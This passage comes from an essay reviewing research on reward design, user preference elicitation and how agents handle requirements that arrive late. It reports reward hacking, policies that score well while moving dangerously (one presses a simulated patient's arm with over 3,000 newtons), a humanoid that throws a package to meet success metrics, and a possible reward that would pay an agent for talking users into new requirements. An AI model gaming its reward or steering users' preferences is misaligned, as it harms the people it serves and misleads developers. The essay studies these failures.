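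Repairing such a reward may not require starting again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's reward r and learns a correction g, so the agent trains on r + g. The method compares the trained agent's behavior with a reference policy's, and mainly lowers the reward for steps that gave the worse behavior too high a score. It needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a formula generated the preferences in the experiments, so the results don't show how well the method works with people whose answers change.

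### Rewards that fit only one training setup

Revising a reward until the agent behaves well can also produce *reward overfitting*, in which the reward works with the algorithm and settings the designer used but not with others. Booth and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. One function gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were not hungry for an average of about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 when the discount factor was 0.99.

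This happened in other cases too. Booth and colleagues ranked all the functions by performance under different settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, tau was between 0.04 and 0.12. A designer who picked the best reward function under one setting would therefore have had little idea how it ranked under another.

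In the study with people, Booth and colleagues report that 68% of experts overfit their reward. They counted anyone who had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 68% is 15 of the 22 participants, out of 30, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. One participant tried a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger over a million training steps, then replaced it with one that gave 1,031.

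The test is rather easy to fail, though. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, which is only four more per episode. Participants tried about four rewards on average, so each had roughly nine chances to fail, one for each pairing of three discarded rewards with three algorithms. Booth and colleagues also ignored the algorithm and settings the participant had submitted. The 68% is therefore good evidence that rewards chosen by trial and error often don't carry over to other setups, but it doesn't show that participants chose badly for their own.

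Something similar can happen with language models. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can train a language model extremely slowly. This happens if it gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the language model is likely to produce. Different language models tend to produce different outputs, so a reward model that trains one well may train another poorly.

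### Checking a reward without training an agent

Designers can catch some mistakes by testing a reward on recorded behavior. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward's ranking of whole runs agrees with a person's. If there are no ties, their score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

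They give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would prefer the parked car. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the method ranks totals rather than single states, it directly addresses the mistake that was so common in Hungry Thirsty.

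Muslimani and colleagues used that game to test the score with 11 practitioners, who had to pick the better of two reward functions. They picked correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the scores, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings.

Writing a good reward was harder than picking one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the score and 20% if not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups had only six and five people, and results varied widely within each. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times, and without it, 50 times.

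All these participants worked from someone else's fixed preferences. The studies therefore test how well people turn known preferences into a reward function, but not whether designers' own preferences change as they watch the agent, as happens in criteria drift.

### Language models take over the revising

In recent systems, a language model writes the reward as code, receives feedback on the trained agents and revises the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems on simulated robots that walk, open drawers or help patients. In most of the systems in the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards per round for five rounds, and the researchers trained a policy on each reward.

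The researchers tested 30 design choices from this literature and their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the final version. The others were to judge rewards by task success, summarize the feedback, and show the language model the last four turns of its history. The researchers built two new systems by adding a few simple choices to an existing one, and the new systems ranked first and second overall.

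Additional rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and the later revisions mainly adjusted the weights. The researchers also compared making 16 attempts in a single round with spreading them over several rounds. Spreading them out made little difference on seven of ten tasks and helped on at most the other three.

Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the *reference reward*, which comes with each task and is hidden from the language model. Across four systems and ten tasks, the distance between the two shrank significantly over five rounds in only one of the 40 combinations and grew in ten. The policies still improved. The systems may have found other good ways to describe the task, or rewards that suited the learning algorithm. BIRD can't distinguish these explanations, because it trained every policy for a given set of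 tasks with the same algorithm.

Wang and colleagues report a result that at first seems more encouraging for revision. In a puzzle called KeyCorridor, agents trained on a language model's first reward function succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 87% for a revised one. The feedback given to the language model included warnings about common mistakes, such as rewarding every step. Agents succeeded only 12% of the time when the feedback was just the success rate and average reward, and 71% when it also included a fixed list of common mistakes.

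Most of that list could have gone into the original request. Wang and colleagues tested this on two puzzles by giving three language models the list and a full description of the game from the start. This removed much of the need for revision. Revising changed the success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

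Bad feedback can also make a good reward worse. Wang and colleagues' system issued a warning whenever an agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. The warning makes sense for a puzzle, but two of their tasks, in which simulated robots ran or hopped, had no definition of success. The success rate was always zero, so the warning appeared every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. For the hopping robot, training longer on the default reward worked much better than revising it.

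### High scores and strange movement

Two of BIRD's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which system had produced them. They rated whether each policy did the task (*completion*) and usually also whether it did the task the way they expected (*naturalness*). In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these policies flailed wildly. Two policies that the researchers wrote by hand, which hopped backward or rocked in place, earned comparable rewards.

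A policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but was dangerous. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The two raters agreed well on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the 24 clips they both saw, but less well on naturalness, with 0.54 across 17 clips. These samples are small, and both raters were authors who knew the tasks and the purpose of the study, so their agreement is weak evidence of how other people would rate the clips. Some preferences are clear without a larger survey, though, such as not wanting a robot to crush a patient's arm.

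Each rater compared the clips with their own expectations, which may have differed, so the lower agreement on naturalness doesn't mean that one of them was wrong. The raters were also less consistent with themselves on naturalness. When a rater unknowingly saw a clip again, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.71 for naturalness and 0.91 for completion. This could be noise, or the raters may have had no settled view of how a robot arm should move when it opens a drawer.

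Booth's experts and BIRD's raters therefore illustrate different problems. The researchers had told the experts that the agent should avoid hunger, but many wrote a reward for something else. Comparing the agent's behavior with the stated goal is enough to expose this kind of mistranslated requirement. BIRD's naturalness ratings concern something the reference reward had left out. A limit on how hard a robot may press on someone's arm is almost certainly a requirement people had but didn't state, while they may notice or form a preference for how it opens a drawer only as they watch.

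Unnatural movement can also result from a reward function that mistranslates the instruction, if the user did specify how to move. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid that would stay in contact with a package while pushing it to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revised its rewards using success rates and other statistics, produced a humanoid that threw the package, which counted as a success by those measures. In Lee and colleagues' system, an AI model watched videos of the agent, scored how well it followed each part of the instruction and described what went wrong. The resulting humanoid pushed the package as asked.

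But AI judges also miss things. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI judge tested in BIRD was off by about 0.42 on average for the policies with the highest benchmark scores, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some important things, such as the force on a patient's arm, are also hard for anyone to see in a video.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. For the inbox agent, the first might penalize archiving a message that needs an answer, while the second adds a small bonus for opening a message before filing it. If the agent starts opening the same newsletter hundreds of times, the developer can remove the bonus without asking the user. If the agent answers a letter of condolence, the developer has to change the statement of the task and needs to ask the user how.

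## Can questions and examples settle what users want before training?

A developer would rather find out how the user feels about letters of condolence before training the agent than after. Asking works well when the user has a requirement but hasn't stated it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed necessary information from instructions to AI agents and supplied it partway through. On one set of tasks, agents without a clear goal solved 40% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. When they received the missing goal a tenth of the way through, they solved 78%, almost as many as the 80% for agents with full instructions from the start. But the researchers had taken the missing text from complete instructions, so a right answer always existed. A user who hasn't formed a preference can only guess or say they don't know.

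### A five-minute interview

In *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), a language model interviews the user. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of interview in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for the user to judge. The topics were which online articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. For comparison, some of the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences instead, and others labeled existing articles. Everyone had up to five minutes.

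Participants then judged a set of test cases, such as 16 articles, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. When it gave an 80% probability that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much each method improved this score compared with having no information about the person, and gave more credit to methods that improved it quickly.

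Open-ended questions did significantly better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for stealing bread. Part of the advantage was speed. After the full five minutes, the interviews still generally did better than the other methods, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description.

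People also overestimated how completely they had described their preferences. Those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. One participant wrote that an email address "should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in .edu. This person had probably seen .edu addresses before but didn't think of them, in which case a question about other endings would have been enough to bring out the preference.

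Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a description, and saw no overall shift. This is good evidence that the interviews didn't push everyone in the same direction. However, the averages could also stay the same if one interview made someone more tolerant of stealing bread and another made someone else less tolerant. Some participants may also have formed their opinions while judging the test cases, and the researchers used those judgments as the correct answers.

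### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that most AI agents treat users as experts who can answer any question about what they want. Someone buying their first hiking boots can name a price, but may never have heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe. Asking how deep the lugs should be won't help them. CoPref, the model of users that Saracay and colleagues propose, borrows three types of feature from economics:

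| Type of feature | What the user needs | What unlocks the preference | Possible example for an inbox agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | A question, an example or an explanation | Whether to keep tax receipts |
| Experience | To see some options | An example | How warm an automated reply should sound |
| Credence | Technical knowledge | An explanation | How long deleted mail should stay recoverable |

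A CoPref user starts with preferences about only a few features. Each message from the agent adds any feature that it brings up in the right way, so the set of features grows as

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ ∪ {features unlocked by the agent's message}.

Saracay and colleagues tested the idea on 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, so none could answer about every feature straight away. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of those where they asked for an explanation.

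These percentages probably overstate how well the help worked. Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check later whether it had lasted. They also didn't ask anyone the same question twice without help in between, so some people might have come up with an answer anyway. On the other hand, they counted "I don't care" as a settled preference, although some of those participants may not have known enough to care.

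The CoShop benchmark tests whether agents can give simulated shoppers the right kind of help. Each shopper's hidden target is a piece of clothing, a film or a book that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalog of tens of thousands of items and recommends five. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by that point, and the agent succeeds if the pick is the target.

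Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could uncover every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

The benchmark's rules make questions fail on some features, so these numbers can't confirm that questions fail this way. CoShop does show that the models didn't adapt. Their instructions summarized the three types of feature, yet no model volunteered technical explanations. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. The models also described their examples poorly. When the researchers substituted complete descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

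The benchmark is also harsher than real shopping. It infers the type of each feature from purchase records, so simulated clothes shoppers can't say whether they want something waterproof until they see an example, and simulated readers can't say which author they want without an explanation. Most real people could answer both questions. A real shopper might also be happy with several of the five recommendations, but CoShop accepts only one.

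### Rewarding a model for discoveries

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong, so the user suggests a "unique tone". The model asks what kind of tone, and the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realizes only after several more turns that they want to reveal something personal while keeping their emotions in check.

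Kim and colleagues trained models to help users get there sooner. Their simulated users each have one or more *intent trees*, in which general requirements branch into more specific ones. For example, "includes an animal" could lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". Users can discover a requirement only after the one above it, and can ask only for what they have discovered. Let Iₜ be the requirements discovered by turn t, and R(Iₜ) the undiscovered ones directly below them. The update rule is

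Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {requirements in R(Iₜ) that the response asks about or satisfies}.

A user who has thought no further than "pet" can't answer "What type of pet?", but a story about a cat, or a question that mentions cats, reveals their preference.

Near misses also count toward discovering a requirement. If the hidden requirement is a cat, each near miss, such as a dog, adds 0.25 toward a threshold that the simulator sets at random between 0 and 1. The first time the threshold is crossed, the requirement becomes "emerging" and the user can hint at it. The second time, the requirement is discovered. With a threshold of 0.6, each stage takes three near misses.

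The model's reward for a response is

|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ| − length penalty,

or one point per newly discovered requirement, minus up to one point for length. In most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250. A 650-token response that reveals two requirements therefore earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points, while a short question that reveals nothing earns zero.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The table compares the best version trained with DiscoverLLM against the best alternative. It gives the percentage of hidden requirements that users discovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered.

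| Model and task | Best alternative | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The alternatives included the original models, with and without instructions to help users discover what they want. The instructions made Llama worse on all three tasks because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Given the same instructions, Qwen offered concrete options, and its scores rose or stayed level.

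The evidence from real users is weaker. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. With the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the DiscoverLLM version led the original model by one person. Some participants said the DiscoverLLM version had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

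### Simulated users with a hidden target

A CoPref user's hidden target already determines what they will prefer on every feature, although Saracay and colleagues write about helping users "construct" preferences. DiscoverLLM's users have a target too. A language model builds an intent tree by listing the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing meets, then working backward to vaguer ones. Users in both systems never give up a preference. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery rather than construction, and that their assistant can only bring out what users are already disposed to want.

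CoPref and DiscoverLLM therefore model preferences that users already have but haven't noticed. If one of two identical CoPref users talks to a cautious agent and the other to a bold one, they may notice different features, but they will agree about every feature both have noticed. Real people might disagree, like the students whose prices for an annoying sound depended on which length they priced first. High scores in these simulations would show that an agent can uncover an existing preference, but not that examples can settle one that hasn't formed yet.

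We can't tell from the human studies either whether people noticed a preference or formed one. Someone who asks for a crew neck after seeing several necklines may have done either. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of their 75 conversations. They may have missed some, since they checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged. But even an accurate count wouldn't show whether the preferences existed beforehand, because the students who priced the annoying sound were consistent too.

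Some newer simulators include users who change what they ask for. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users to change their requirements gradually and to be uncooperative when an agent asks for clarification. In *AcCoRD* (2026), simulated shoppers and travelers have fallback preferences, which they reveal only when the agent has trouble meeting their first choice. This is more realistic, but AcCoRD sets the fallbacks in advance, so the agent can't influence what they are. A simulator of unformed preferences would have to make what the user ends up wanting depend on what the agent showed them. DiscoverLLM's reward would then be risky, because an agent could earn points by talking users into new requirements.

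Simulated users also tend to be more cooperative than real ones and less likely to leave, according to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026). A real user may quit halfway through a long interview that works in simulation.

### Answers that mislead the developer

A question that users can answer may still be too abstract to help. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then rated answers from 21 language models. Their stated priorities did little to predict which concrete features they rewarded, such as length or formatting. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. Asking an inbox user whether replies should be under three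 sentences is therefore probably more useful than asking how much they value brevity.

Answering questions can also make people less careful afterward. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still on the screen. Those who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reviewing each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

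They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% compared with 61%), which is reasonable because these matched the preferences they had just given. But they were worst at catching mistakes in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with a mistake there and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. For example, a recommendation might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but have it arrive a week too late. Similarly, a user who has been interviewed thoroughly about an inbox agent may be slow to notice a mistranslated requirement on a topic the interview covered.

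### Short samples and long tasks

A picture of a sweater or a draft of a poem shows the user most of what they will get, but a sample of an agent's work shows much less. Economists originally defined an experience feature as one that buyers could judge only by using the product, whereas CoPref treats seeing an example as enough. A user can judge the tone of a reply from one sample, but they may change their mind about how often the agent should interrupt them with questions after a month of use.

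People also judge samples before they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had people shop with the help of a chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%. A second chatbot learned from feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Its rating barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23%. The researchers had told participants what to look for, so the ratings fell because people learned new facts rather than discovered new preferences. Similarly, a user who approves a neatly cleared inbox might not know which messages the agent deleted.

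Watching the agent work may not be enough to reveal such facts. In *GAUGE* (2026), people rated transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. Of the transcripts they found satisfactory, 57.5% came from failed attempts, which is almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. When the researchers deliberately made an agent worse in several ways, the highest-rated of the worse versions was one that stopped in the middle of the task. Developers who show users sample runs should therefore also show them what each run changed, for example with a list of deleted messages.

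A small sample will also usually miss rare cases. If one message in 1,000 is a letter of condolence, a random sample of 50 messages has about a 5% chance of including one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), yet an agent that handles 20,000 messages a year would handle about 20 of them. The developer can add awkward cases deliberately, and GATE suggests that a language model can help invent them. But training itself causes some of the behavior that users would object to. A developer who rewards the agent for every message that leaves the inbox probably won't think to include a mass deletion among the samples, because a developer who expected one would have changed the reward.

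## Do agents do better with all requirements at the start or in stages?

Some requirements will reach an agent late, even if the developer questions the user carefully beforehand. Two studies seem to disagree about how much this matters. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did much worse when an instruction arrived in pieces than all at once. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents completed more tasks when the requirements came in stages.

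### Sixty snowballs, one fact at a time

Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing tests into several messages. One instruction was a school math problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers too early may divide 60 by 20 and say three hours. Once the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour, the model has to change its answer to five hours, because Jay gains only 12 an hour.

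The researchers took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user. The researchers report that 15 models averaged 90% with the whole instruction and 65% with the pieces, but their detailed results show a larger drop. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the models averaged about 84% with the whole instruction and 49% with the pieces.

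Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording did not cause the problem. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused it.

The models mostly became less consistent rather than less capable. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their earlier answers. They also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation.

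### Building a program request by request

Feng and colleagues' benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in which an agent extends an existing program. In one, the user of a drawing program first wants a menu for adding connected shapes. Later requests include connectors that follow the shapes when the user drags them, and blur effects. Automated tests check all the features requested so far, as well as what the program could do originally. Twelve models attempted every task once in each of three ways:

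| How the requirements arrived | Working sessions | Tasks completed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | One | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| In stages | One per request | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| In stages, with failure reports | One per request, plus up to two repairs per stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

All 12 models completed more tasks when they got the requirements in stages than when they got them all at the start, by 5 to 20 percentage points. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, went from 59.0% to 68.9%, and to 72.1% with failure reports.

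### Why the results differ

The tasks are quite different. In the conversation test, the pieces together define a single answer, so the model usually can't work it out from the first message. FeatureLoop's first request is normally for something the agent can build and finish. In the staged runs without failure reports, the first feature worked after the first session about 75% of the time.

Some of FeatureLoop's later requests also have little to do with the earlier ones. One task combines checking a server module with formatting lengths of time. Feng and colleagues classed 32 of the 147 later requirements as separate capabilities that shared only the program or product with earlier ones. It isn't surprising that an agent does better with unrelated jobs one at a time. Laban and colleagues argue that tests of separate subtasks overestimate how well models handle conversation.

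A coding agent also has a workspace that persists between requests. It can open the files and run the program to see what already works, whereas a chat model has only the conversation, including its own wrong guesses. The workspace probably helps, but neither study tested its effect separately.

Newer models are a less convincing explanation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the conversation tasks with GPT-5.2 and revealed the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's average score still fell from above 90% to 48.5%. FeatureLoop's models came out later, between July and September 2026, so they may cope better, but finding out would require running them on the conversation test.

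Staging lets agents do more work, which probably explains much of the difference. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 1.6 million tokens when it received all the requirements at the start and 8.2 million when it received them in stages. Feng and colleagues gave no further sessions to agents that started with the full specification, so their results can't separate the benefit of staging from the benefit of working longer. Two attempts from the full specification would have used about 13.8 million tokens on average, only slightly more than one staged run, although someone would have had to pick the better attempt.

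Agents also used the fewest tokens per completed task when they got all the requirements at the start. Including tokens from failed runs, they used 17.0 million, compared with 23.4 million when requirements came in stages and 27.8 million with failure reports. A user who cares most about completion would choose stages, but one paying for many similar tasks might not.

But extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. Laban and colleagues' models could also answer after every message, and a conversation counted as a success if any answer was correct, yet the models still did worse. Another attempt seems to help more when the agent can inspect and test its work than when it just writes another reply.

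### Repairs that fail and features that break

Failure reports raised the completion rate by 12.4 points. Agents received reports on 733 stages that had failed after the first session, but fully repaired only 113 of them (15%) within two tries, 95 on the first try. Each report described at most two problems, in terms of what a user would see.

Feng and colleagues' counting method makes repair look harder than it is. A stage passes only if everything requested so far works, so one lasting fault can make every later stage fail. Nine tasks in the programming language TypeScript accounted for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those 354. In the other tasks, agents repaired 99 of 379 failed stages, or 26%.

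Some of the successes that seemed to come from failure reports were luck. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without failure reports but completed it when they were available, and in 28 cases the reverse happened. But in 57 of the 119, the model never received a report in the successful run, so it had followed the same procedure as before and happened to do better. Luck can also turn a success into a failure, so the average gain is still a reasonable estimate, but a single success of this kind is poor evidence that feedback helped.

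Agents also broke working features as they added new ones. In 642 cases, Feng and colleagues rechecked a requirement at a later stage after it had passed its tests, and in 73 of them (11%) it had stopped working. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of its requirements working, while Grok 4.6 kept 33 of 46. In one task, Grok repaired the first stage of a chat program and then introduced an error while working on the second. It added features for four more stages without fixing the error, and finished with one of the six requirements working.

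Agents often missed such problems because they had not checked the feature the way a user would use it. This was true in about 75% of failed runs. For example, an agent might test an internal function while the live program was still using the old code. A developer who adds a rule about receipts to an inbox agent should therefore test the agent on whole inboxes and check again that it still keeps messages that need an answer.

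### Getting models to use late information

The simplest remedy is to repeat what the user has already said. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, which scored 93% when it got complete instructions and 59% when they arrived in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message raised the 59% to 65%. Restating everything once at the end raised it to 77%, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last.

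Liu and colleagues think models can do these tasks but misread the user. Training models to be helpful encourages them to guess what a typical user would want. If the user adds a detail without objecting to the guess, the model may assume the user approves of it. Liu and colleagues therefore put a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request, which the assistant answers. The mediator follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with complete instructions that had succeeded.

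The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, and those of two other models by 20 and 21 points. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since GPT-4o-mini gained only 1 point from a summary of the conversation and 3 from a system for storing facts from it, compared with 20 from the mediator.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because users leave out information that the model needs. This doesn't fit the test they used, in which the user has supplied everything by the last message. As support, they say that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance, but in Laban and colleagues' results, models lost about 40% and kept about 60%.

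Training can in fact close most of the gap, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, first trained five models on examples of waiting for missing facts or asking for them. They then had each model process the same problem in two forms. One form listed all the pieces in a single message, and the other was a conversation that included the model's own earlier replies. Training adjusted the model so that the probabilities it gave to each word of the final answer in the conversation moved closer to those it gave with the single message. The share of the gap that this closed is

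(accuracy after training − accuracy before) / (single-message accuracy − accuracy before).

For Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, this is (71.7 − 44.7) / (71.5 − 44.7), or about 100%. The lowest figure among the five models was 75%. Learning to wait by itself raised Llama's accuracy only to 55.6%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the method might work less well on the much larger models that companies use for agents.

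Waiting may also have a drawback that these tests can't measure. A model that waits for every detail gives the user no early drafts to react to. That does no harm when a simulated user has all the details from the start, but a real person may not notice a preference until they see a draft that violates it.

### The target never moves

Both tests fix what the user wants in advance, as CoShop and DiscoverLLM do. In FeatureLoop, if Qᵢ is the set of requirements at stage i and K is the last stage, then

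Q₁ ⊂ Q₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Q_K.

Requirements only accumulate, and nothing the agent builds can change Q_K. The tests therefore measure how well agents handle information that arrives late. They can't show whether people change what they want when they see results, although practitioners who build agents often report discovering requirements that way.

A real user might also withdraw a requirement, such as a request for an empty inbox. The agent would then have to drop it, whereas in FeatureLoop it would always be right to keep it. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this, in which the simulated user gave false numbers and corrected them later. Their trained Llama model was about as accurate with this user as with one who made no mistakes. Feng and colleagues mention another benchmark, EvoCode-Bench, in which some requests conflict with or replace earlier ones, but its sequence of instructions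 is also fixed.

These results are also about already-trained agents. A developer who revises a reward function and trains a new agent from scratch gives it the whole revised objective at once, so the agent has no earlier wrong guesses to keep. The findings matter more for users who keep correcting a finished agent, and for developers who continue training an existing one and could break behavior that used to work.

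### Seven student teams and one product

Software engineers debated a similar question long before there were coding agents. In the experiment reported in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984), seven teams each built a version of the same small program. Unlike FeatureLoop's agents, the teams could decide what parts of the product should be like. According to a more detailed account in *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995), the teams were UCLA students who had ten weeks in 1982 to write an interactive program that estimated the cost of software projects. Four teams specified the requirements and design before writing the program. The other three had to build and try out a prototype by the halfway point.

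The prototyping teams' programs performed about as well overall as the specifying teams' programs, with roughly 40% less code and 45% less effort. They were also rated easier to learn and use. The specifying teams' programs did better on functionality and robustness, and had more coherent designs that were easier to integrate.

This pattern makes sense given the product. Boehm had already published the formulas for estimating costs, so a prototype could reveal little about what the program should calculate. But the teams had to design the menus, forms and commands themselves, and trying an early version is a good way to find out whether they are annoying to use.

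But the experiment is weak evidence about how much effort prototyping saves. It compared three teams with four, so one unusually good team could have made a large difference. The prototyping teams also had more experience, averaging 53 months of programming and 18 months of Pascal, compared with 36 and 7 for the other teams. Boehm and colleagues did the rating themselves, scoring the programs from 0 to 10, so the ratings don't show what ordinary users would have preferred.

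Mathiassen and colleagues had two more student teams build the same product in 1990, using a mixture of specifications and prototypes. Their programs were at least comparable in quality to the earlier ones on all four ratings. But these students had better tools and fewer other courses, and Mathiassen and colleagues say the findings from so few teams are not conclusive.

Better evidence is hard to get. Kwan and Berry point out in *Specify First or Build First?* that a controlled comparison needs many repetitions, so researchers can usually run one only on small problems. Programmers also differ enormously. In a 1965 experiment, one was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

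Kwan and Berry also describe a drawing program whose customer insisted on getting the requirements right first. The developer had planned two months for this but spent nearly five, and wrote 11 versions of the user's manual. Design, programming and testing then took about four months instead of the planned six, and the project finished on time. The customer had already used several prototypes by earlier students, so this apparent success for specifying in advance relied on detailed requirements from someone who had seen the software work.

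Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect developers to return to planning in advance, because coding agents make code easy to produce and engineers see less of it. Someone then has to say precisely what the code should do. But agents also make prototypes easier to build, which weakens the old argument that a team should settle the requirements first because changing a finished program takes so much work.

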